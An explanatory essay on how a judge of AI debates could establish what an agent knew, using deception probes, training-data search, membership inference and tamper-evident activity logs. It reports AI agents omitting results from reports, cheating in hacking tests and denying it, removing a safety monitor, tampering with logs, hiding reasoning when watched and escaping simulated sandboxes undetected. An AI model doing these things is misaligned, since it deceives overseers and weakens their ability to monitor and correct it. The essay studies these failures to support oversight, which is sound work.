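No single internal method was best for every secret. Descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features raised the auditor's success on gender from 52% to 85% but lowered its score on the encoded instruction. The resemblance method was best for the instruction but barely helped with gender. An investigator who doesn't know the secret can't tell which method is best for it, and trying them all raises the chance of finding something incriminating by accident.

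An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results for the secret word. The researchers had trained the models only on material related to the secret, which biased their activations towards it and made the internal methods "unrealistically effective". They fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. But the models in the final version still learned their secrets through brief, dedicated training. A retraction notice that appeared only once or twice among trillions of words of training data may leave a much fainter trace.

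Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover these secrets just by talking to the secret-keeper for longer. In their experiments, the methods that read no activations were also the most successful.

### What a probe may really be reading

Herrmann and Levinstein's probe failed on negated sentences because it had learned something that only correlated with truth. Hewitt and Liang warned in 2019 that accurate probes can mislead in this way, and researchers now check probes with control tasks. For example, someone could label each paper "retracted" or "sound" by tossing a coin, then train a probe to predict the labels from passages about the papers. The model has no information about the coin tosses, so if the probe succeeds on new passages about the same papers, it has memorized each paper's label. Only the margin by which a probe trained on the real labels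 outperforms this one is evidence of the model's knowledge.

A control task doesn't catch a probe that has picked up a related concept, such as criticism instead of retraction, and it doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines a particularly deceptive version of the first problem. Researchers often train lie detectors by telling a model to be honest in half of the cases and to deceive in the other half. A probe that only detects which instruction the model received will agree with the correct label at the rate

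$$\tfrac12\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. If it lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 90% of the time when told to deceive, this probe will look 92.5% accurate without detecting any lies. If the model always obeys, it will look perfect.

The paper tests for this by inserting replies that are neither true nor false, so the two instructions don't differ in whether the model lies. The probes could still separate the instructions. Similarly, if an AI debater is assigned to defend a false claim, a probe might respond to the assignment rather than to anything the debater is withholding.

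### How often deception probes raise false alarms

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents that use tools, shows that a general accuracy figure can be misleading. Its probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a deceptive case would score higher than an honest one about 98% of the time. But when the researchers set the threshold to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsified results. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 18.9%.

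Even a 2% false alarm rate may be too high, because it applies to each of an agent's many turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, an honest agent that took 100 turns would have an 87% chance of triggering at least one. At a rate of 1% per turn, the chance would still be 63%. Keeping the chance to 1% for the whole run would require a rate of about 0.01% per turn. False alarms probably cluster in particular runs, which would lower the chance that a given run has one, but a twelve-hour research run could involve far more than 100 turns.

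The strongest results also concern falsification, which made up most of the positive examples. A detector that also covered concealment and equivocation caught 35.9% of cases at the 2% setting. A silent debater falls under concealment, and an agent that omits a run from its report may not have written anything false for a lie detector to find.

The probe was used to judge Google's Gemini, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it replayed a record of Gemini's run. Such a probe can pick up signs of deception in the record, but it can't prove that Gemini had something the record doesn't contain.

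*Telling FIBS* (2026) is more favourable to probes, reporting that they detect sabotage and catch deception that models don't put into words. The probes were trained on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model knowingly said something false. The transcripts come from deception games, models instructed or pressured to lie, and models playing disreputable characters. A small share covers special cases, including assistants that misreport what a tool returned earlier in the conversation.

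The paper estimates, from another model's assessment of the transcripts, that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. That is low, but it makes a false-alarm rate of 0.1% hard to confirm, because many apparent false alarms could be labelling errors. Labels of this kind also work better for the unreported run than for the remembered retraction, because a model reading a transcript can check an assistant's report against a tool's result but not against what the assistant remembers from training.

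In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief. One case they question is the simulated stock trader with the secret tip, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used to test deception probes. The model plays a trading bot with an elaborate personality, so it may be acting out a story in which nobody is really deceived.

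In another test, a model plays a guard who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. Models in such scenarios almost always stopped role-playing when the researchers told them to. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed, in which case its false statements about itself were honest.

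Results from another probe give some support to their worry about artificial scenarios. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained a probe to tell tests from ordinary use and applied it to four common sets of deception prompts. The probe classified as tests all of the insider-trading prompts, 94% of the prompts about deliberately underperforming, and 81% of those about role-playing, but 37% of a fourth set, whose prompts are short and more realistic. A deception probe that does well on the first three sets may have learned partly to recognize tests.

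*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes on models playing characters who hold false beliefs, and treats the probes as differing mainly in their training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. If that is right, a probe's low false-alarm rate for one kind of lie is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

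Possession is easier to label than deception because it doesn't depend on intent, so nobody has to decide whether an agent was role-playing. A developer could give 1,000 agents the same research task, show half of them a file with a contrary run, and count how often a probe wrongly indicates that agents in the other half have seen it. For information learned in training, the developer would need two versions of the model, only one of which had seen the retraction notice. That would be more expensive, but it would measure the false-alarm rate that the judge needs to know.

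### Audits without innocent models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for auditing models for hidden behaviour. It provides 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An automated investigator with a choice of tools tries to find the behaviour. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the audited model, which again favours questioning over reading activations. Models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour were harder to audit than those trained on synthetic documents.

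All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can measure how often an investigator misses one but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. The closest thing to a comparison with such a model is in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which compares 13 of these models with the ordinary Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and more often than Qwen3-14B did by a margin confidently above 20 percentage points.

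Only seven of the 13 passed. An investigator who found nothing in one of the other six might have been largely right, but the benchmark would count that as a failure. This comparison tests whether the guilty models are really guilty. It does not measure how often an investigator would accuse Qwen3-14B, and no auditing benchmark appears to report that rate as of December 2026.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar game with a single model, whose hidden motive led it to do things like add chocolate to every recipe. Without access to its training data, auditors who could read its activations as sentences found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. The improvement is large, but the method still failed in at least 85% of attempts to find a motive that was certainly there.

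Better evidence about false alarms comes from using the same tool to detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and marked the transcript as positive if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic reports positive results for 26% of problems on a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of tests for destructive actions, but for less than 1% of real conversations. The low rate in real conversations is encouraging because this rule gives each transcript 50 chances to produce a false alarm.

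This rate is for one broad theme, however, and the descriptions are most reliable for broad themes. It may not apply to a claim that the agent remembers a particular retraction. Nobody can check the positive cases directly, because the model's suspicions can't be observed.

### From research to monitoring

AI companies have a growing reason to read activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work with effects within 18 months. One concern is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

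Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. Investigations of unwanted behaviour also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written reasoning may not reveal. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says of monitoring in general that many techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

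A monitor that reads activations can be useful even if it often makes mistakes, because an alert leads someone to investigate further. Anthropic advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming them by independent methods before fully trusting them. The tools also take a lot of compute, generating hundreds of tokens of description for each activation, so an investigator has to choose which moments of a long run to examine. In a debate about the catalyst, a description suggesting that the agent had seen a bad result would be a good reason to search its files from that hour, but an adverse inference based on the description alone could make an honest agent lose the debate.

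## Training-data records as proof of what a model knows

Tools that read activations are least reliable on details such as the journal and date of a retraction. The developer has another source of evidence, the text it used to train the model, which it usually collected before any dispute began. If the retraction notice is in that text, the agent's opponent can argue:

1. The notice was in the agent's training data.
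2. Models learn what is in their training data.
3. Therefore the agent has the information that the journal retracted the paper.

A developer can often search the training data to find out whether it covered a paper's retraction. If it did, the agent may still not have learned of the retraction, depending on how many documents covered it and how varied their wording was. Finding no coverage doesn't prove that the agent is unaware of the paper's flaws, because it may have worked out that the paper is unsound without reading a notice. Training records also can't show whether the agent knows about the unreported run, which took place after training.

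### Searching for the notice

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. The tool compares a model's response with 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds on average.

Lookup is fast because the researchers sort the data beforehand. In effect, they copy out the text from each token to the end of the collection and put the copies in alphabetical order, though the index stores only the starting positions. A computer can then look up any phrase as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, halving the list about 42 times. If the phrase isn't there, the entries on either side of where it would belong show how much of its beginning occurs somewhere in the data.

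OLMoTrace does this starting from every token in the response. It discards matches that lie inside longer ones and keeps the most distinctive of the rest, about one for every 20 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance. For example, when OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the same words in the training data and displayed the documents containing them.

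The tool cannot trace a retraction that the agent never mentions, so an investigator would have to search the index for the paper's title, its identification number or a phrase from the retraction notice.

Exact matching also misses documents that use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming variables and other identifiers. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below another method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. Each new name broke a long match into short fragments that many other documents shared. A search for the notice's wording could also miss a news story about the retraction.

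Even an exact match doesn't show that the model learned something from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause. Influence estimates address causation directly, using the way training adjusts a model's weights to estimate how much each document contributed to a particular output. *TRAK* (2023) describes a way to test such estimates. Researchers train an existing model further on a set of abstracts and note which facts it gets right only afterwards. They then check whether the method identifies the abstracts that contain those facts.

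An investigator could estimate how much the retraction notice raised the probability that the model assigns to the sentence "The journal retracted this paper", even if the agent never wrote it. A large increase would be evidence that the notice was in the training data and that the model learned from it. But Liu and colleagues consider influence functions, the classical version of this method, intractable for trillions of tokens. A developer might have to find candidate documents by text search first and estimate the influence of only those.

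### Guessing from outside

Someone who can't see the training data can try membership inference, which means looking for signs in a model's behaviour that a particular text was in its training data. A common sign is that the model finds the text unusually predictable. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that this can't provide convincing evidence about a commercial model, because nobody outside the company can establish the false-alarm rate:

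$$\text{false-alarm rate}=P\big(T(f,x)\in S \mid f\text{ trained without }x\big)$$

Here x is the text, f is the model, T is a measurement such as how well the model predicts the text, and S is the range of results that counts as positive. Measuring this rate would require training the model many times without the text, and an outsider has neither the rest of the training data nor the money to do that.

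In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models for one of the strongest tests. Their largest had a billion parameters, and they used just over 20 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of OLMo's training data. They describe weaker tests, which avoid training comparison models, as brittle.

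Testers often estimate the false-alarm rate on texts published after the model was trained, which can't be in its training data. This estimate can be far too low. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the notice has a 50% chance of being predictable to a model trained without it, because of randomness in training, but the newer texts are never predictable to that model. The true false-alarm rate is then 50%, but the tester measures zero. Differences in subject and style between the notice and the newer texts can also make the comparison misleading.

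This uncertainty matters to a judge. If a test flags 40% of the texts a model has read and 1% of those it hasn't, a positive result multiplies the odds that the model has read a text by 40. If the test instead flags 20% of the texts the model hasn't read, a positive result only doubles those odds.

It is particularly hard to show that a model was trained on a single retraction notice. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that larger models, trained on more data with fewer passes through it, show weaker signs of having been trained on any one text. Newer tests compensate by combining evidence from many texts, but the opponent has only one notice, or a few.

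Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests also give false alarms on texts that resemble something the model has read. They imagine an auditor presenting such a test in court and the accused company discrediting it by demonstrating these errors. Retraction notices often use standard wording, so a model that had read other notices from the same journal might predict this one well without having read it.

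Some of these errors matter less in a debate than in a copyright case. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model trained without the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" in the same story, because other training text mentions the character. In a copyright case, that result would wrongly suggest that the company had copied the books. But a debate judge wants to know whether the agent has the information, even if it learned of the retraction from a blog post.

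Zhang and colleagues also describe tests with a known error rate. A publisher could hide a random string, called a canary, in the web page containing each notice. Someone could later check how well the model predicts that string compared with others the publisher might have chosen. If the real string ranks in the top k of N candidates, the false-alarm rate is at most k/N, so a place in the top 10 of 1,000 gives at most 1%. This limit holds only if the publisher chooses the string at random and the string doesn't affect anything else in the training data. A positive result would show that the model was trained on the page, but not that it retained information about the retraction.

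It would be better evidence if the model reproduced a long passage from the notice. Zhang and colleagues mention 50 tokens as a typical minimum length, with a prompt short enough that the model can't be copying from it. If the passage includes the retraction, reproducing it proves that the model has it, without a search of the training data.

### From a document count to a probability

If a notice was in the training data, the model is more likely to know what it says, but how much more likely? For each question put to the models, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. Models with up to 176 billion parameters were more accurate when there were more such documents, and the paper reports evidence that this relationship was causal.

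The paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on rarely mentioned facts. Models now store far more of these facts, but Calderon and colleagues found that they still recall rare facts less often than popular ones. An obscure retraction may appear in even fewer documents than the facts on little-read Wikipedia pages.

The number of documents can also mislead if most are copies. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, repeating one biography over a thousand times didn't make up for the lack of varied wording. An investigator should therefore count the separately worded accounts of the retraction as well as the total number of documents.

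Suppose a search finds 12 documents about the retraction, of which nine are copies of the notice and three are separately written reports. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The developer finds 200 other retractions with similar coverage and asks the model about them in a setting where it has no incentive to hide anything. The model correctly identifies 46% of the papers as retracted. It also wrongly describes 10% of comparable sound papers as retracted, which suggests how often it would guess "retracted" without knowing. If k is the share of the retractions that it can really report, then

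$$0.46=k+0.10(1-k),\qquad k=0.40$$

Based on the count of 12 documents, there is a 40% chance that the agent can report the retraction. The chance that it has the information is at least that high, because its weights may store facts it can't recall.

But the agent in the debate has denied knowing of a retraction, and the judge should take that into account. Suppose that half of the agents able to report a retraction would admit to it. Of every 100 agents, 20 would know of the retraction and deny it, while 60 would deny it because they couldn't report it. The chance that the agent is withholding the retraction is then 20 out of 80, or 25%, so an adverse inference based on the training data alone would be wrong three times out of four.

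The estimate is still useful as a starting point for weighing other evidence. Suppose a probe has the same error rates as the possession test in the earlier example (90% detection and 5% false alarms). If it flags this agent, the chance of possession rises from at least 25% to at least 86%. The judge in the earlier example started at 10% and reached two thirds.

These figures depend on finding comparable retractions. A model trained heavily on chemistry might remember this chemistry retraction much better than a biology retraction with the same coverage. The developer should also choose the comparison group before seeing the results, or it could pick one that favours its agent.

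### Knowledge pieced together from hints

Models can also know things that none of their training documents contain. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could recover information that developers had removed from its training data. In one test, a model learned from scattered hints that an unnamed city was Paris, and used this to answer further questions. Models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. Models trained only on inputs and outputs of a mathematical function could define the function and calculate its inverse. The models in all three tests did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing examples in the prompt.

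A research agent might similarly have read about failed attempts to replicate the method's results and noticed that later papers used a different calibration step. It could then infer that the method was unreliable, or even that the journal had probably retracted the paper. But the models in *Connecting the Dots* learned from data that researchers designed to point to one answer, and hints about an obscure chemistry paper would be fewer and less consistent. The agent would also struggle to infer the date of a retraction or the journal's stated reason.

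An opponent could use this kind of inference to support the charge that the agent knew its method was unreliable, but would need more specific evidence to support the charge that the agent remembered a retraction.

If a search of the training data finds no report of the retraction, the agent is less likely to know of it, but it still might. The search may have missed a reworded report, or the agent may have inferred the problem. The agent may also have found the retraction notice online while working, in which case the notice would appear in its activity log rather than its training data.

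The date of the retraction can be more informative than the search. If the journal retracted the paper after the developer had finished collecting data, the model can't have learned of the retraction in training. The investigator needs the developer's records to establish when collection ended, because published cut-off dates may be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged using some data from after its official cut-off.

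### Who can search the data

Anyone can search OLMo's training data, but developers usually keep theirs private. The company running an AI debate has often trained the debaters, so it can search its own files. Privacy becomes an obstacle when the judge works for a regulator or a customer and must rely on the developer's word.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary describes the main sources and collections but doesn't list every document. It might show that a developer had collected pages from a journal's website, but this is only evidence of routine, like the school nurse's habit of writing comments. It doesn't prove that the developer collected a particular notice.

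Courts can order closer inspection of training data. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to know how much of their work it used for training. In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools for searching its training data efficiently. The court ordered it to set up a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The plaintiffs reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI engineers later erased the experts' programs and search results from one machine.

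The news organisations now allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content before saying it couldn't do so efficiently. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026) reports that in August the company told the court it had not misrepresented its ability to search or violated an order to preserve evidence. Much of the sanctions motion concerns chat logs, and as of December 2026 the court does not appear to have ruled on it.

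The dispute would have been easier to resolve if OpenAI had built a searchable index of its training data when it trained its models. OLMoTrace runs on one rented machine with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of storage, so cost is a weak excuse for a large company not to build one, even if it has several times as much data.

### When the developer has deleted the data

A group of authors is also suing OpenAI over two datasets called Books1 and Books2. According to *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis in 2018, the company used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and it deleted both datasets in mid-2022. The authors, as the Class Plaintiffs (2025), say that OpenAI also deleted everything else it had downloaded from the site and that, by the company's own account, it has never deleted any other training dataset. Earlier in 2025,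 OpenAI (2025) had told the court that none of the models it then offered had trained on books from the site.

Unlike in *HCC v. Flowers*, nobody disputes that the evidence existed or that OpenAI had it. The parties disagree about why OpenAI deleted it. The company first told the authors that it had deleted the datasets because it no longer used them. It later withdrew that explanation and said it didn't believe it could give any reason without revealing confidential legal advice. A magistrate judge ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had given up its right to keep the relevant communications with its lawyers confidential, but Stein, the district judge, set that ruling aside in February 2026.

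This makes an adverse inference harder to get, since Rule 37(e) requires proof that a party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. OpenAI also recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the authors, who say these versions are incomplete. If the recovered versions contain the books in question, the rule offers no remedy, because the evidence isn't lost.

According to the news organisations' motion of July 2026, the authors planned to file a separate motion over the deletion before the two sides asked for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). Both sides filed their summary judgment motions in September, according to the Authors Guild (2026). As of December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on whether the deletion was spoliation.

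Developers sometimes delete data as part of a legal settlement. Andrews reports in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean* that Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and to delete the books it had obtained from two pirate libraries, along with its copies. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

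Deleting a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so a model may retain a document that its developer can no longer search for. Where the law allows, a developer could keep a digital fingerprint of each deleted document, which is a short code computed from its text. Anyone with a copy of a document, such as a retraction notice, could then compute its code and check it against the saved fingerprints, though a copy that differed by a single character wouldn't match.

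## Activity logs as proof of what a system saw and did

Evidence of the unreported run has to come from records of the agent's own work. To open a file or start an experiment, a language model has to write a request, known as a tool call, which ordinary software carries out before returning the result as text. That software can save each request and result, with the time, in an activity log. A judge doesn't have to trust the agent for entries that this software writes.

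### What each entry proves

Imagine that the catalyst agent worked overnight and left these entries:

| Time | Entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | The agent asks to repeat the comparison | The agent requested a second run | Whether the run took place |
| 4:00 | The laboratory's software reports that the job finished and saved a file | A second run took place and a file exists | What the file contains |
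| 4:02 | The agent opens the file | The contents entered its context window | Whether they affected its work |
| 4:05 | The agent saves a note about the file to its memory | It could still look up the note later | Whether the note is accurate |
| 4:06 | The agent writes in its reasoning that the repeat looks worse | The agent described the result this way | Whether the description is right |
| 7:30 | The agent sends a report that mentions one comparison | The report left out the second run | Why |

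The 4:00 entry is the most important because it comes from the laboratory's software. It shows that a result exists and, if the agent can read the folder containing the file, that the agent has it. The 4:02 entry shows that the agent read the file, which rebuts the excuse that it overlooked this one among thousands. The memory note matters because the file might later disappear, and the text the agent read at 4:02 might have dropped out of its context window by morning.

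An investigator needs to know how the software behaves. Some programs might record a job as finished even if it crashed and saved an empty file. A test like the one missing from *CCA Recordings* would reveal this. Opening a file may also return only the first few hundred lines, leaving out bad measurements further down. A log that saves the text the agent received is therefore much better evidence of what it saw than one that saves only the file's name.

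An agent that received the whole file may still not have used it, just as Claude Opus 4.6 saw the rigged tool's result but kept its own answer.

Logs can help with the remembered retraction by elimination, though they don't record what a model's weights contain. If the agent names the journal, date and reason for the retraction, and a complete log of its inputs contains no mention of the retraction, the details must have come from its weights.

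### Inferring the result of the unreported run

If the log contains the whole results file, the judge can read the result and doesn't need to infer it. An adverse inference is most useful when the log contains only the 4:00 entry, which identifies the result but doesn't show what it was.

The likelihood ratio for silence, 1/(1 − qd), shows how much this entry adds. Suppose the agent would disclose 90% of helpful results (d = 0.9) and no harmful ones. If the judge saw a 10% chance that the agent held a second result (q = 0.1) before reading the log, the ratio was 1.1. The log raises q to nearly 1 and the ratio to about 10. If the judge initially thought the second run was equally likely to have gone well or badly, the agent's silence raises the chance that it went badly to 52% without the log and 91% with it.

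The 4:00 entry doesn't show d, though, and 90% may be too high. An agent might leave out successful repeats as too dull to mention. If it reports only 30% of them, the ratio is just 1.4.

Older logs can supply a better estimate. In an invented example, the developer finds 150 earlier repeats whose results it can read. The result supported the agent's claim in 100 of them, and the agent reported 80 of these. The result contradicted the claim in the other 50, and the agent reported 20. Of the 50 repeats the agent left unreported, 30 (60%) contradicted its claim. That is reason to ask for the file, but weak grounds for deciding the debate.

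An agent's silence is more informative when the judge has asked for a file by name. An agent may leave a good result out of a report, but it has little reason to refuse it to a judge who knows that it exists. If the agent would refuse requests for 2% of good results and 50% of bad ones, a refusal multiplies the odds that the result is bad by 25. This inference requires that the file still be available. If the laboratory's software deletes old files every night, the agent's failure to produce this one is no evidence of what it contained. A log that records deletions would show whether the agent or the software removed it.

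### Models that left out what they had seen

Anthropic found an omission of this kind through a log while testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, describes a conversation in which a simulated user invited the model to look up whatever made it most curious. The model searched for recent progress in understanding the insides of neural networks. Another AI system, which was running the test, invented the search results, including news stories claiming that Anthropic had closed its own research team in this field during a scandal.

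The model was told that the user would not see the search results. It ignored the results and wrote a cheerful summary of the field from its training data, presenting the summary as recent developments. Without the log, a reader would have had no reason to suspect that the search had returned something different.

The log proves that the model received the stories and left them out, but it doesn't show why. Anthropic thinks the likely cause was training that taught the model to ignore suspicious tool results, because attackers can hide instructions in them. In support of this, a sparse autoencoder feature for such attacks was active on the search results. A feature labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" was active too. When researchers had the model write analyses of the conversation as an outside commentator, 12 of the 30 raised the possibility that the reply was uncooperative or deceptive.

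The missing stories were fake, so a judge who inferred that they were true would have been wrong. A research agent might omit a run because it thought an instrument was faulty. It should still report the run and explain the fault. If it didn't, its silence would be evidence only that the run looked bad, which is weaker than evidence that the catalyst is bad.

Anthropic found a second case in another early version. Because of a formatting error, the model saw two versions of the same file, one with harmless advice and the other with instructions for escaping its restrictions. It told the user only about the harmless one. These two isolated cases, both in versions that Anthropic never released, can't establish how often models omit things, but they show that a log can be used to determine whether a model saw something even when its answer gives no hint of it.

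In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a wider gap between records and self-reports in tests of hacking ability. Each model had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system while following rules about what it could attack. An automated monitor read the full record of each attempt and found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. When researchers asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time.

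Some of these answers may have been honest, since a model can misunderstand which actions the rules allow. A judge should therefore ask about a specific action, such as whether the agent opened a particular file, before asking whether it did anything wrong. Even then, the answer may be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor while copying code and later wrongly denied it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

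### Written reasoning is the agent's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers often save it in the same log as the tool calls. But the model writes this text itself, so it is closer to testimony than to a record of a tool call.

Researchers test such testimony by putting a hint in a model's prompt, identifying the questions where the hint changed the model's answer, and checking whether the model mentions this. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this test with questions from a multiple-choice exam. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason before answering, described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training.

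How often a model acknowledges a hint can depend heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked through 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

At these rates, the judge learns little when the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the second run. If only an agent influenced by the result would mention it, and such an agent would do so 59% of the time, finding no mention multiplies the odds of influence by 0.41. At a rate of 7% the multiplier is 0.93, and at 2% it is 0.98, which is practically no evidence.

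A mention of the repeat is much stronger evidence. If the agent writes that the repeat looks worse and that it will leave that result out, it has made a statement against its own interest, as the defendant did in *Internmatch*. The judge should still check for the 4:00 entry, because models sometimes describe results they never received.

Written reasoning has also become easier for models to control. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which describes more than 13,000 tasks that come with instructions about the reasoning itself, such as avoiding certain words. The 13 models it tested followed those instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*.

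The title was soon out of date. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that when OpenAI ran these tests on GPT-6 Astra, the model followed the instructions 60.9% of the time on reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that someone was monitoring it. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

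AISI reached a similar conclusion in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report, says that, by the institute's figures, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes. An agent with this ability could easily notice that a table of measurements contradicts its claim without writing anything about it in its reasoning.

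Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when AISI told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A long research run would therefore give an agent many chances to include something it was trying to omit. But these tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models omit things without being told to.

AISI also tested a monitor that read only actions. In 64% of runs, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off refused to try to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment. When it did try, it escaped without triggering an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This is worrying if the goal is to stop an agent in time. It is less of a problem for a debate judge, because an investigator who already suspects a second run can search the log for it, whereas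 a monitor has to notice that something is wrong among thousands of ordinary actions.

### Who keeps the log

The agent should not be able to edit its own log. OpenAI's agents have tried to tamper with records of their work, according to 凤凰网科技, though the evaluator METR found no evidence that any succeeded in altering their written reasoning.

The developer may also have reasons to hide something, especially if it sells the agent or profits from its results. The copyright case against OpenAI shows how much can depend on the company that keeps the logs. The news organisations asked for 120 million chats to see what ChatGPT had written for its users, but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, OpenAI then proposed to search this sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work.

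A magistrate judge rejected the proposal, and District Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. OpenAI had to produce all 20 million chats, with identifying information removed. The court held that even chats without the plaintiffs' articles were relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with those articles. A debate judge has a similar reason to ask for an agent's whole log from the night in question, since 20 good runs are much weaker evidence if the agent picked them from 200.

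In the motion for sanctions they filed in July, the news organisations also accuse OpenAI of deleting other chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. One possible sanction would bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, according to Moreno. OpenAI is contesting the motion, which still appears to be undecided. As of early November, the court had not ruled on the copyright claims either, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

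If OpenAI did delete chats, then those chats existed, but it is hard to show what they contained and whether the remaining chats are still a fair sample. Barring OpenAI from using the sample would resemble the remedy in *INA Corporation v. Iran*, where the tribunal disregarded the audit.

### Making later changes detectable

A developer can keep logs in append-only storage, where new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed or deleted. This protects the entries from the agent, but whoever administers the storage may be able to turn off the protection.

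A cryptographic chain makes changes detectable even if the administrator is dishonest. It uses short codes like the fingerprints of deleted documents, which a hash function computes from a text. Nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same code. The software computes a code for each entry from the entry and the previous code:

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\Vert\,e_i)$$

where e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two texts together. If someone alters entry 500, its code changes, and so does every later one. Anyone who saved the code for entry 1,000 can recompute the chain and see that it no longer matches.

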